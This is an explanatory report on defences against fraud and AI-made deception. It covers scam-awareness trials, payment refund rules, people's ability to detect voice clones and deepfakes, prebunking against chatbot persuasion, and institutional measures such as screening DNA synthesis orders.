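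Bird and Mazer estimate that offering the game nationally would save Ugandans $3.5 million to $4.5 million a year, and would cost as little as $30,000 if phone companies carried the calls free. Their calculation omits the players' time. The game takes 18 minutes on average, so 8.3 million players would spend about 2.5 million hours on it, and each hour would save $1.40 to $1.80 in a year. That may be worthwhile where wages are low, but it is far less impressive than the return of more than 100 to 1 advertised in the policy brief. People might also be less willing to play outside a trial if they aren't paid. IPA's *Can Interactive Mobile Phone Games Help Consumers Detect and Prevent Fraud* reports that participants earned 1,000 shillings, or about 27 US cents, for completing the game.

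### Mass warnings

Most public campaigns resemble the Ugandan text messages more than the game. In September 2020 the Danish bank Spar Nord used its online banking site to warn customers over 40 about callers pretending to be from the bank, the police or the tax office. *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?* (Jensen, Gerlings and Ferwerda, 2024) compared fraud among older and younger customers in the six months before and after the warning. It found no sign that the warning helped, although most of the victims had fallen for phone calls of the kind it described.

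The study had only 247 fraud victims, so it could have missed a modest benefit, and it doesn't show how many customers read the message. A fraud specialist at the bank also pointed out that a bank looks odd telling customers not to trust anyone who claims to be from their bank.

Evidence about national campaigns is even thinner. Jensen and colleagues describe a month-long campaign in Australia and New Zealand that distributed 282,000 flyers. It raised awareness and reporting, but its evaluation provided little evidence about whether fraud fell. Britain's best-known campaign, Take Five to Stop Fraud, urges people to pause before they pay. No published evaluation appears to measure whether it has reduced losses. Button writes in *What Really Works in Preventing Fraud Against Older Adults?* that this kind of work badly needs better evaluation.

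A warning by phone can work better than a flyer. Jensen and colleagues also describe an experiment in which volunteers called 895 past fraud victims and warned some of them about a scam. When a mock fraudster called two or four weeks later, those who had been warned were harder to deceive. Warnings about the same scam the mock fraudster tried produced the firmest refusals, but their effect seemed to fade with time, while the effect of warnings about a different scam did not.

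### Disputed cash withdrawals

These lessons are all meant to reduce the number of victims, but the law determines who pays for the fraud that remains. Who pays also affects how much fraud there is, as the Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson showed with cash machines. When an American customer denied making a withdrawal, the bank had to refund the money or show that the customer was trying to cheat. British banks could generally insist that their systems were secure and that the customer must therefore be mistaken or lying.

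Anderson and Tyler Moore wrote in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006) that British banks spent more on security than American banks and still suffered more fraud, even though the British banks seemed to have the better deal. They attributed this to carelessness among British bank staff, who knew nobody would take complaints seriously. American banks lost money whenever their machines failed, so they had a reason to find the weak points.

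This comparison can't isolate the effect of the law because the two countries differed in other ways. But it fits the theory of the least-cost avoider. A customer can keep a PIN secret but cannot inspect a cash machine's software or the bank's records.

Regulation E, the US federal rule, is unusually generous to customers who make mistakes. Herley explains that a customer who reports an unauthorised transfer within two days can lose no more than $50, even if they wrote the PIN on the card. However, the rule applies to payments that somebody else makes from the customer's account, and Del Mastro sent the money herself.

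### Refunds for people who were tricked

Britain has gone furthest in protecting fraud victims who make the payment themselves. Since 7 October 2024, a bank must normally refund up to £85,000 to a customer whom a criminal has tricked into sending money to another UK account. The sending and receiving banks each pay half, so a bank that lets criminals open accounts shares the cost. Banks may deduct up to £100 and can refuse to refund customers who were grossly negligent, but neither exception applies to vulnerable customers.

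In the rule's first nine months, banks returned 88 per cent of the money lost in the cases it covers, according to the Payment Systems Regulator. In 2023, when refunds were mostly voluntary, banks returned about 62 per cent of the money lost to all such scams, according to UK Finance, their trade body. The two figures cover somewhat different payments, but victims bear less of the loss than before.

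Other governments have made refunds depend on whether a company failed to do its job.

| Rule | When a company pays | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| UK reimbursement rule | Almost always, with the cost split between two banks | In force since October 2024 |
| Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework | When a bank, or failing that a phone company, neglected a listed duty | In force since December 2024 |
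| Australia's Scams Prevention Framework | When a bank, phone company or online platform breached its duties | Became law in February 2025, with detailed codes to follow |
| EU payment rules | When a fraudster posed as the customer's own bank, or the bank's fraud controls fell short | Provisional agreement in November 2025 |

Under Singapore's framework, the bank pays for the loss if it failed in its duties, which include sending alerts in real time and imposing a 12-hour delay on risky activity after a customer sets up a new digital security token. If the bank met its duties, the phone company pays if it failed in its own, such as filtering scam texts. If both met their duties, the customer bears the loss. The framework covers only phishing in which criminals steal login details and take the money themselves.

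The EU agreement would also let banks recover money from online platforms that knew about fraudulent content and failed to remove it. Britain's rule has no equivalent, so a bank there pays for a scam that began with an advertisement on social media.

None of the four rules would clearly have entitled Del Mastro to a refund. The British rule excludes payments sent abroad, as hers were, and Singapore's excludes payments that the victim authorised, as she did. Her caller did not pose as her bank, and under the Australian or European rules she would probably have had to show that a company had neglected its duties, perhaps by failing to question several transfers in a few hours. A victim of voice cloning can therefore bear the whole loss even in a country with a generous refund law.

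### Whether refunds make customers careless

Banks object that people who expect a refund will take less care, and that some will invent scams to claim one. The £100 deduction and the exception for gross negligence are meant to discourage this.

So far, British figures give the banks' objection little support. UK Finance counted 20 per cent fewer of these scams in 2024 than in 2023, though most of that fall came before the rule. In the first half of 2025, the number was 8 per cent lower than a year earlier. If customers had become much more careless, the number should have risen. But losses rose by 12 per cent over the same period, so the average loss per case was about a fifth higher. People may have taken less care with large sums, or criminals may have put more effort into investment scams, which tend to involve larger losses. Banks were also improving their checks, so the totals can't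 show whether customers became more careless.

The cash-machine comparison supports the same conclusion, because American customers had more generous protection and their banks still suffered less fraud. It also shows that, although a refund may make a customer slightly less careful with one account, refusing refunds can make a bank less careful with all its accounts.

### Meta's scam advertisements

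Online platforms earn money from scams in a way that banks mostly don't, because fraudsters pay them for advertising. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, projected in late 2024 that advertisements for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10 per cent of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, according to internal documents reported by Reuters in November 2025. Meta also estimated that its users saw 15 billion higher-risk scam advertisements a day.

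According to Reuters, Meta banned an advertiser only if its systems were at least 95 per cent certain of fraud. It charged higher rates to suspicious advertisers below that threshold, which was meant to discourage them but also brought in money. In the first half of 2025, the team responsible for vetting advertisers could not take measures that would cost the company more than 0.15 per cent of its revenue. According to one document, the scam advertisements with the greatest legal risk brought in $3.5 billion every six months, which was expected to exceed the cost of any regulatory settlement.

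Meta said that the documents gave a selective picture and that the 10 per cent estimate was rough and included many legitimate advertisements. It also said that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by more than half in 18 months. The documents include plans to reduce the share of revenue from such advertising. But even if the true share were half of Meta's projection, Meta would earn about $8 billion a year from these advertisements, and users and their banks would still bear the losses.

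Liability could change the 95 per cent threshold. Suppose a suspicious advertiser pays a platform $1,000, and its customers will lose $5,000 if it is a fraud. A platform that owes the victims nothing earns $1,000 by keeping the advertiser, however suspicious it looks. If the platform had to refund half of the losses, it would expect to lose money on any advertiser more than 40 per cent likely to be a fraud. It would then ban far more fraudsters, but also many honest businesses. At that threshold, up to six in ten of the advertisers it banned could be honest.

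## Whether people can learn to recognise and resist AI-made deception

Education is meant to stop deception from working, while refund rules decide who pays once it has. The fraud trials suggest that a good lesson can help somewhat. But voice-cloning tools improve every year, so a course that protects people now may not protect them for long unless it is updated.

People need three separate skills. The first is recognising that a voice, picture or text came from a machine, as Deborah Del Mastro needed to do with a fake voice. The second is discounting content, or giving it no weight, once they know it is fake, as a voter has to do with a video labelled as a deepfake. The third is resisting a misleading argument or a mistake from a system that is openly an AI, as a patient may have to do when a chatbot gives a confident wrong answer about a drug.

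Training helps people recognise AI-made deception, but mainly when it comes from the systems the training covered. Their ability to discount or resist it depends less on how realistic the fakes are, though people find both harder than one might expect.

### Telling real from fake

*As good as chance*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Diel and colleagues, pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants. On average, people judged correctly 55.5 per cent of the time. The confidence interval runs from 48.9 to 62.1 per cent, so they may have done no better than guessing. They scored highest on voices, at 62 per cent, and lowest on text, at 52 per cent. All the papers date from October 2024 or earlier, so these figures are old by the standards of AI.

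Tests of newer systems have had similar results. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Barrington, Cooper and Farid copied the voices of 220 people with ElevenLabs' software and asked 300 listeners whether each recording was real. In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), 87 people judged 36 video clips, half of them from generators such as Google's Veo 3. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) used nearly 18,000 videos, most of them from nine generators. The review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) includes a test in which 63 university lecturers judged excerpts in the style of German theses.

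| Material | Fakes recognised | Genuine items recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned voices | 61% | 67% |
| Video generated from a written description | 43% | 64% |
| Video animated from a still image | 79% | 64% |
| Crisis videos from nine generators | 60% | 72% |
| Academic text | 57% | 64% |

Guessing would score about 50 per cent, except on the crisis videos, where reviewers could also answer "uncertain". Viewers mistook most of the clips generated from a written description for real ones. People also did not accept roughly a third of the genuine items as real, so too much trust does not explain all their errors.

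Barrington and colleagues gave another 304 listeners a task closer to Del Mastro's. These listeners heard two recordings and said whether the same person was speaking, and nobody told them that some voices were artificial. They accepted a clone as the original speaker about 80 per cent of the time, though they rarely confused two real people who sounded alike. The speakers were strangers to them, so the experiment can't show whether a mother would notice an error that a stranger would miss or be too frightened to listen for one.

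People often don't realise when they are failing to spot AI-made pictures. In *What you see is not what you get anymore*, 104 people judged pictures from five image generators. They recognised 87 per cent of the pictures from Kolors as AI-made and 29 per cent of those from FLUX.1-dev, but their average confidence fell only from 71 to 65 out of 100. Five pictures per generator are too few to rank the generators reliably, but the results suggest that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

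### Whether newer fakes are harder to spot

These results can't show a trend, because each study used different material and participants. The best evidence would come from giving similar people the same test every year as one system improved, but nobody appears to have done this.

Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, came closest. They randomly assigned 524 people to judge faces from one of five generators, released between 2020 and 2025. Everyone then took a short lesson, either on flaws in artificial faces generally or on the flaws of the generator they had been assigned, and judged a new set of faces. The table gives the participants' accuracy on single pictures.

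| Generator | Before the lesson | Change after general lesson | Change after specific lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 (2020) | 57% | +11 points | +10 points |
| StyleGAN3 (2021) | 65% | +7 | +14 |
| GRAM-HD (2023) | 72% | +5 | +13 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 (2024) | 89% | −7 | +8 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 78% | +1 | +12 |

Images from the newest generators were easier to spot than images from the oldest. StyleGAN2 was built to make only one kind of picture, such as faces, and its mistakes are small and local, like hair that merges with skin or earrings that don't match. Stable Diffusion and GPT-5 can generate almost anything, but their faces often look too polished, which untrained people notice.

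In an experiment described in *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, people spotted faces from older generators more easily than those from StyleGAN and StyleGAN2. For voices, Barrington and colleagues cite earlier studies in which listeners were right 70 to 80 per cent of the time, but those studies used less advanced cloning tools.

The choice of pictures may affect detection as much as the generator does. *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) also tested StyleGAN3, but its untrained online participants caught only 31 per cent of the fakes. The study left out any face with glasses or a hat. Guo and colleagues found that glasses and earrings exposed more than half of the StyleGAN3 faces that wore them, so excluding accessories removes some of the best clues.

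Tests that select difficult pictures tend to produce low scores. Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, report 62 per cent accuracy over about 287,000 judgements in an online quiz. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, chose hard cases from the image generator Midjourney, and accuracy was 54 per cent. In a test described in ANU's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026), researchers first screened out faces with obvious flaws, and people with average ability did only slightly better than chance. Fraudsters can also discard flawed pictures, so tests on unselected pictures probably overstate how safe the public is.

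### What training adds

A general lesson on the flaws in artificial faces made almost no difference to how well people told GPT-5's pictures from real photographs. It made people worse at judging Stable Diffusion's pictures, because they began to doubt real photographs. A lesson on the flaws of the particular generator used helped in both cases. But outside an experiment, someone looking at a profile picture doesn't know whether a generator made it, or which one.

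Guo and colleagues tested 342 of their participants again after five months and found no significant loss of accuracy. Their lesson lasted better than the one on investment fraud, which wore off within six months without a reminder. But the faces came from the same five generators as before, so the result shows that people can remember such a lesson for months, not whether it would still be correct after the next generator is released. The newest generator in the study was already more than a year old when the paper appeared. Guo and colleagues expect any fixed list of flaws to go out of date quickly, and designed theirs so others could add to it.

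Several other trials have found gains of about ten percentage points. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues gave 32 US government analysts a 30-minute lesson on pictures from Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion. Immediately afterwards, the analysts' accuracy was 9 points above their initial 72 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 2.7 to 15.4). They could zoom in and take as long as they liked, which few people do when scrolling on a phone. In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025), Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel compared five short lessons among 1,200 Americans, and the best raised accuracy by up to 13 points. According to Kamali and colleagues, the most effective lesson pointed out typical flaws, while an earlier experiment found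 no significant benefit from a written checklist without example pictures.

Some training mostly makes people more suspicious. Kamali and colleagues mention that lessons on faces tend to help people spot fakes but make them less accurate on real pictures. Rehman, Meier and colleagues (2025) tested one such lesson on 184 people in *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*. Gray and colleagues' five-minute lesson raised the share of fakes that ordinary viewers caught from 31 to 51 per cent. But once the real faces they wrongly rejected are counted, these viewers improved only from worse than guessing to about as good as guessing. Not all training has this side effect. Geissler and colleagues' lessons did not lower trust in real pictures, and the intelligence analysts improved mainly by accepting more real pictures.

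Training has helped less with voices. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* found that brief practice changed how listeners' brains responded to artificial speech but did not make them any better at identifying it. The researchers hope that a more specialised course could improve identification too, but until one does, there is little reason to expect training to protect someone in Del Mastro's position.

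Diel and colleagues report that training and other help brought average accuracy to 65 per cent across the older studies. The other help included AI detection tools and versions of the fakes with exaggerated flaws, so training alone may achieve less. In *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026) report 62 per cent for experiments that tried to improve detection of deepfake faces, and advise caution about its practical value.

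Software may be better suited than people to recognising AI-made deception. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found that the best AI models now beat the average adult of every age group tested. The portraits came from July 2025 versions of two families of generator, and Kamali and colleagues warn that detection software is less accurate on cropped or compressed pictures. But developers can update a detector for all its users at once, whereas people trained to spot fakes would each have to take a new course.

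### One fake call in 200

Accuracy of 65 per cent is even less useful than it sounds, because most phone calls are genuine, whereas in the experiments usually about half of the voices or pictures were fake. Suppose that 1 call in 200 uses a cloned voice, and that a trained listener catches 65 per cent of the fakes but wrongly doubts 35 per cent of genuine calls. These figures are invented, but the two percentages are close to what Barrington and colleagues' listeners managed without training.

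Out of 20,000 calls, 100 are fake and 19,900 are genuine. The listener doubts 65 of the fakes and 6,965 of the genuine calls, so fewer than 1 in 100 of these doubts are right. Most people would soon stop taking their doubts seriously, as the computer users Herley described did with warnings about security certificates.

Getting better at recognising fake calls by ear would not help people much, because genuine calls far outnumber fakes. If a listener caught 95 per cent of fakes and doubted only 5 per cent of genuine calls, more than ten in every eleven calls they doubted would still be genuine.

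Now suppose that people ignore how the voice sounds. Instead, if a caller asks for money, a password or secrecy, they hang up and call the person back on a number they already have. Suppose also that every fake call includes such a request, and so do 2 per cent of genuine calls.

| Method, over 20,000 calls | Calls doubted or checked | Fakes caught | Genuine callers affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained ear | 7,030 | 65 | 6,965 |
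| Calling back | 498 | 100 | 398 |
| Calling back, but only half the time | 249 | 50 | 199 |

Calling back catches more fakes than a trained ear, with far fewer checks, and works just as well against a perfect imitation. It is also less insulting, since a family that always calls back isn't accusing anyone of being a machine. But people have to follow the rule, and someone who remembers it only half the time catches fewer fakes than the trained ear does in the table. The table's first row is generous to the trained ear, though, because it is calculated as if the listener acts on all 7,030 doubts.

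Scammers try hard to stop people from checking, as Del Mastro's caller did, and a relative may not answer the phone. The Ugandan phone game, which taught a similar habit, cut the number of fraud victims by a fifth. That is useful, but far less than the rule could achieve if everyone always followed it.

Organisations can also check whether a claim is true without recognising a fake. Kamali and colleagues describe how an AI-made picture of a badly damaged railway bridge in Lancaster circulated after a minor earthquake in December 2025. Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway infrastructure, stopped trains until it had inspected the bridge. This delayed 32 services, but the inspection established the bridge's condition regardless of how convincing the picture was.

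People checking a claim need a source that the deceiver doesn't control. Kamali and colleagues cite Aslett and others, who found that people who searched online to check false news sometimes came to believe it more.

### Believing a video one knows to be fake

Labelling AI-made content can spare people from having to recognise it themselves. The EU's AI Act relies partly on this approach by requiring those who use AI to make a deepfake to disclose that it is artificial. Disclosure protects viewers only if they then disregard what they saw.

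Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested whether warnings stop deepfakes from influencing people. In their first two experiments, participants watched a video in which a fictional local official, John Carter, seemed to admit taking a bribe. Some first read a warning that the video was a deepfake. In the second experiment, 86.5 per cent of those who saw the deepfake without a warning judged Carter guilty because of it, compared with 47 per cent of those who were warned. In a third experiment, a vegan influencer seemed to confess to eating meat, and the warning reduced the share who believed this because of the video from 87.5 to 56 per cent.

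The warnings therefore helped, but they did not fully protect even the people who believed them. Across the three experiments, 129 participants saw a warning and accepted that the video was fake, yet about half of them still relied on its content to conclude that the person was guilty. Among people who saw a version with the confession drowned out by noise, only 10 to 12 per cent reached that conclusion from the video.

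This may be partly because the stories were invented. People don't decide that a film character is innocent because the film is fiction, and participants may have answered the same way. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with 1,250 British adults. Participants read about a hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake witness name a politician as the driver. Those who had read a warning thought him guiltier than did those who never saw the video, but less guilty than did those who saw it without a warning. This case was also fictional, so the size of the effect on real accusations is uncertain.

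Clark and Lewandowsky also gave some people a vague warning, telling them only to be aware that deepfake videos exist. The warning did not make them more likely to think the video was fake, but it made them less sure of Carter's guilt, even when they watched a genuine recording. A campaign that only tells the public to beware of deepfakes gives this kind of warning, which Clark and Lewandowsky advise against. Falsely labelling the genuine recording as a deepfake did more damage, reducing the share who found Carter guilty based on it from 90 to 66 per cent. A politician caught on camera could benefit from the same doubt by claiming that the footage is fake.

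Labels on written arguments seem to do even less. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed people messages about public policies, some labelled as written by AI and others as written by a human. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. Nearly 95 per cent of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how far people changed their minds. Other experiments have had different results. In one, described in the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), people found the same arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI.

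Ignoring a label that says an AI wrote a message isn't necessarily a mistake. The label doesn't tell readers whether the message is true, and they seem to treat it accordingly. An argument for a policy can be sound whoever or whatever wrote it, whereas a viewer who knows that a confession is faked should disregard it, because it is no evidence of anything.

### Learning the tricks in advance

To resist manipulation, people need to notice what a message is meant to do. The most common way to teach this is prebunking, which shows people a weakened example of a manipulative technique and explains how it works before anyone uses it on them. Psychologists call this inoculation, by analogy with vaccines. A short video might explain scapegoating so that viewers recognise it when a politician or a chatbot does it.

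Prebunking works fairly well when researchers ask people to judge examples. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 participants, which found that prebunking helped people tell reliable from unreliable content without making them distrust everything. Longer videos seem to work better. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* found that 50-second videos made viewers better at distinguishing manipulative posts from ordinary ones, while 20-second versions mostly did not, though they helped people name the technique.

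*AI Watchdog* cites another five studies, with 7,286 participants, in which prebunking helped people identify emotional manipulation but helped them tell true claims from false ones only when they were also reminded to think about accuracy.

The results are worse in more realistic settings. *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* reports several studies with 3,881 participants, some of whom scrolled through a simulated social media feed. A lesson about emotional manipulation, shown in the feed, did not reduce their engagement with emotional posts. In the earlier experiments, researchers had pointed people towards the posts that mattered, but people scrolling through a feed have to notice those posts themselves, as hospital staff had to notice a phishing e-mail among their ordinary work.

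The protection also fades. According to the American Psychological Association's statement *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, it lasts a week or somewhat more, or three months or longer if people get brief reminders. Kamali and colleagues describe a similar problem with ordinary media literacy advice. In one test, Facebook's tips for spotting false news improved Americans' judgement by 26.5 per cent at first, but the benefit did not last.

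### Arguing with a chatbot

Most of this research used posts and videos. Unlike these, a chatbot can respond to each objection, and it may give good advice in one sentence and push a product in the next. *AI Watchdog* therefore treats it as an open question whether prebunking carries over to conversations.

Early trials are encouraging. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes two studies in which 3,208 people gave their views on a political topic and then discussed it with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. Some first read a short warning that chatbots can be set up to persuade or manipulate, and this reduced the chatbot's influence. The warning doesn't rely on people spotting flaws in the chatbot's writing, so it would still be useful against a more fluent model, though a more persuasive one might overcome it. The researchers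 measured opinions straight after the conversation, when the warning was still fresh.

A longer exercise gave similar results. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants played the part of a language model in training, and a chatbot then tried to persuade them. The exercise made them harder to persuade. They seemed to become better at telling manipulation from harmless persuasion, and they did not reject everything the chatbot said. The exercise also raised their scores on an AI literacy questionnaire, but people with higher scores were no harder to persuade than people with lower ones.

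This is a problem for anyone who judges a course by such questionnaires. Kamali and colleagues note that most of them ask people to rate their own knowledge, and that there is little evidence the answers measure what they should. Phishing training similarly improved people's knowledge much more than their behaviour. To show that its AI literacy course protects people, a developer would have to test how they respond to a persuasive or mistaken chatbot.

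Many chatbots display a warning that they can make mistakes. This requires nothing more of the developer and leaves users to check the output. Spearing and colleagues describe an experiment in which people read a misleading article written by an AI. A warning that such systems make errors did not reduce the article's influence by itself, but it made a later, specific correction more effective, and the two together removed the article's influence. Clark and Lewandowsky cite a study in which a warning made no significant difference to whether people followed a language model's moral advice.

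A disclaimer may therefore prepare people to accept a correction, but somebody still has to provide it. Someone who asks about an unfamiliar illness may not know which sentence to check, and a warning that is the same on every answer doesn't help them choose.

### Lessons that outlast the model

Some of this education relies on flaws that developers are trying to remove because customers want natural voices and realistic pictures. Other lessons rely on things that don't change as models improve.

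| Lesson | What it relies on | Effect of a more realistic model |
|---|---|---|
| Look for odd teeth, hair or earrings | Visible mistakes | The lesson fails and needs replacing |
| Learn one generator's style | Knowing which generator to expect | Each new version may need a new lesson |
| Be suspicious of all video | General distrust | None, but people also reject genuine video |
| Notice pressure, fear and secrecy | The deceiver's tactics | None, while deceivers still need those tactics |
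| Call back on a known number | A channel the deceiver does not control | None |
| Look up the cited case or source | An independent record | None |

Advice to look for bad spelling in phishing e-mails belongs in the first row, because language models write clean English.

Education can therefore remain useful as models improve if it teaches people what to do instead of what to look for. The evidence for this is still limited. The Ugandan game is the best test of a checking habit, but nobody seems to have run a comparable trial with cloned voices. Teaching people to recognise tactics helps only while those tactics are in use, and a chatbot that persuades through a long series of reasonable-sounding arguments may never use the pressure that people have learned to notice.

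Checking also requires an independent source. Del Mastro had her daughter's number, but someone who has spent three months writing to a new friend online, or to an investment adviser known only through a website and a voice, has no earlier number to call. In these cases, a careful person may have to rely on a bank or platform that can see what the account's user has been telling other people.

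## Defences run by institutions

The resilience that AI developers now call for consists mostly of institutional defences, which require almost no effort from the public. But they only protect people if the organisations running them are ready in time, and most of those organisations have no say in how quickly AI makes these defences necessary.

### Many measures, little testing

More than 100 experts contributed to the second *International AI Safety Report*, part of a series that governments started at a summit in 2023. In it, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) sort resilience measures by what they do about a shock. These are some of their examples for two kinds of attack.

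| | Engineered disease | Cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| Resist it | Screen DNA orders | Find and patch weaknesses |
| Absorb it | Detect outbreaks early, trace contacts | Isolate infected systems, run on backups |
| Recover from it | Use stockpiled vaccines and antibiotics | Restore data from offline copies |
| Adapt afterwards | Strengthen international biosecurity rules | Reward good security, report incidents |

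Organisations would do nearly all of this, but for fake media the same experts put media literacy and public education among the first measures.

These examples come from threats that did not involve AI. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence of how well such measures work against AI-related harms, and noted that a measure that suits one country or language group may not suit another. The lack of evidence matters more for some measures than for others. An antibiotic that kills a germ will work whether or not the attacker used AI, but a team that could patch last year's number of software flaws may not be able to handle this year's.

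One weak point can also undo good work elsewhere. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still late because airline staff could not get to work by road or rail.

Developers bear only part of the harm from the risks they create, so they have limited reason to pay for defences. Bengio and colleagues list funding of $50 million from OpenAI, $10 million from Anthropic, up to £4 million from the UK's AI Security Institute and $2 million from the Societal Resilience Fund. The total is about 0.2 per cent of the $33.9 billion that private investors put into generative AI in 2024, and much of it was for AI literacy and economic research. The OpenAI Foundation's later grants and its $25 billion pledge, which also covers curing disease, are much larger. The comparison with private investment shows that the industry could afford more, but working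 out how much more society needs would require estimates of the harm each measure prevents, and hardly any exist.

### Measuring resilience

*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes assessing how prepared a country is in three parts. Vulnerability covers the conditions that expose the country to harm, such as heavy reliance on digital services. Coping capacity is what it can do straight after a shock, and adaptive capacity is what it is doing to reduce future shocks. Each part has indicators that assessors could look up or ask an expert about, such as how quickly organisations install software fixes, how large the medical stockpiles are, and whether DNA suppliers screen orders.

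A trial on Australia usefully identified gaps, including in medical stockpiles and the government's own cybersecurity practice. The researchers did not attempt an overall score, because nobody has defined how resilient a country ought to be and much of the available data consisted of international rankings, which can show that Australia is ahead of its neighbours but not whether it is prepared. Some indicators are also crude. One suggested measure of a country's supply of cybersecurity professionals is its number of users on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. AI literacy and infrastructure protection both count towards adaptive capacity, so a single score could hide whether a government had strengthened its power grid or only printed leaflets about AI.

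Simons and colleagues used this framework to assess companies. They wrote 16 indicators for companies that deploy AI agents and looked for evidence of each in 21 public documents from Microsoft. Coverage was strongest where resilience also benefits the business, as with tests of what agents can do and security products that Microsoft can sell. It was weaker on firm limits, emergency shutdown, public reporting of incidents and remedies for people an agent harms. Microsoft's guidance also left customers with much of the responsibility for safe use.

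One would expect this pattern if companies neglect costs that fall on others, but the evidence comes from one company, and public documents can't show what Microsoft does privately. The researchers chose Microsoft partly because it publishes an unusual amount, so the gaps probably aren't just due to a lack of published documents.

### Screening DNA orders

Biologists buy synthetic DNA by sending a supplier the sequence they want. The supplier can compare it with a database of dangerous sequences and check that the customer is a genuine researcher with a plausible use for it. If something looks wrong, staff ask questions, and they can refuse the order and report it to the police. The Institute for Progress's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) argues that this is the best place to intervene, because engineering a virus that could cause a pandemic almost always requires bought DNA.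 The paper compares more than 200 alternatives, such as controls on laboratory equipment. Staff at Sentinel Bio, which funds screening projects, wrote it, so it is advocacy as well as analysis.

Leading suppliers have screened orders voluntarily for more than a decade, but tests suggest that the industry overall screens poorly. In a 2025 study, many suppliers shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate checks, though other experts disputed the study's method. The Sentinel Bio authors say that several unpublished studies, including one they worked on, support the general finding. There is a good reason to keep such results private, but outsiders can't check them as a result.

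The software itself can do much better than the industry's record suggests. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, examined how well it detects AI-designed versions of hazardous proteins. Detection was poor at first, but updates raised it to about 97 per cent, according to Particle.news' *AI-Designed Sequences Expose Screening Weaknesses as Stanford Validates Bacteriophage Genomes*. The researchers made none of the proteins, so it is unclear how many of the undetected ones would have been harmful. They told the industry about the weakness in confidence, which gave it time to prepare the updates.

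Good screening software helps only if suppliers use it. The Institute for Progress guide sets two targets for 2030: more than 80 per cent of suppliers should screen, and 90 per cent should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If both were met exactly and an attacker chose a supplier at random, screening would stop 72 per cent of dangerous orders (0.8 × 0.9) and the other 28 per cent would ship. The plan therefore also relies on deterring attackers and on police following up reports.

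The guide compares this to LoJack, a hidden transmitter that let American police trace stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities where fewer than 2 per cent of cars had one, because thieves couldn't tell which. This kind of deterrent works less well against someone planning a pandemic, who needs to succeed only once, than against a car thief, who works every week and will eventually pick a car with a transmitter. In the guide's own model, thin coverage is nearly useless, and protection improves quickly only after 50 or 60 per cent of suppliers screen. The model's probabilities are largely a matter of judgement, because there is no known case of anyone using synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon.

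Suppliers pay for screening and presumably pass some of the cost to customers. Checking the DNA sequence is cheap because free tools exist. Checking the customer costs about $14 by hand and $1.18 with AI's help, according to a study the guide cites. For a typical gene-length order of $70 to $210, a manual check would add 7 to 20 per cent to the price and an AI-assisted one less than 2 per cent. A British analysis estimated that compulsory screening would return £3.50 for every £1 spent and bring a net benefit of £150 million a year, which implies a cost of about £60 million. In *Competitive Compliance*, Franz, Hovde and Weathers (2026) expect broadly similar results in the United States.

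Screening has a modest cost, but a supplier that pays it can lose business to one that doesn't, and the benefit goes to everybody. Responsible suppliers have therefore repeatedly asked governments to make screening compulsory.

### A legal duty to screen

On 4 June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking for mandatory screening and recordkeeping for nucleic acid synthesis. The think tank FAI helped organise the letter, and its notice *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists Nobel laureates, security experts and leaders of American DNA manufacturers among the other signatories. The AI executives gave up little by signing, since the new duty would fall on the DNA manufacturers, whose signatures therefore count for more.

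GEN's *Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* calls for a law requiring suppliers to keep records as well as screen orders. It urges Congress to "act this session" and individual states to consider their own rules based on existing guidelines.

California did so within four months. CalMatters' *AB 1864* (2026) records that the bill, which OpenAI had endorsed three weeks earlier, became law on 30 September. Anyone who makes synthetic DNA in California or sells it to a customer there must follow the federal screening framework of September 2024 and declare on a public website that they do, with penalties of up to $5,000 a day for violations. The same rules apply to makers of benchtop synthesisers, machines that print DNA in the customer's own laboratory.

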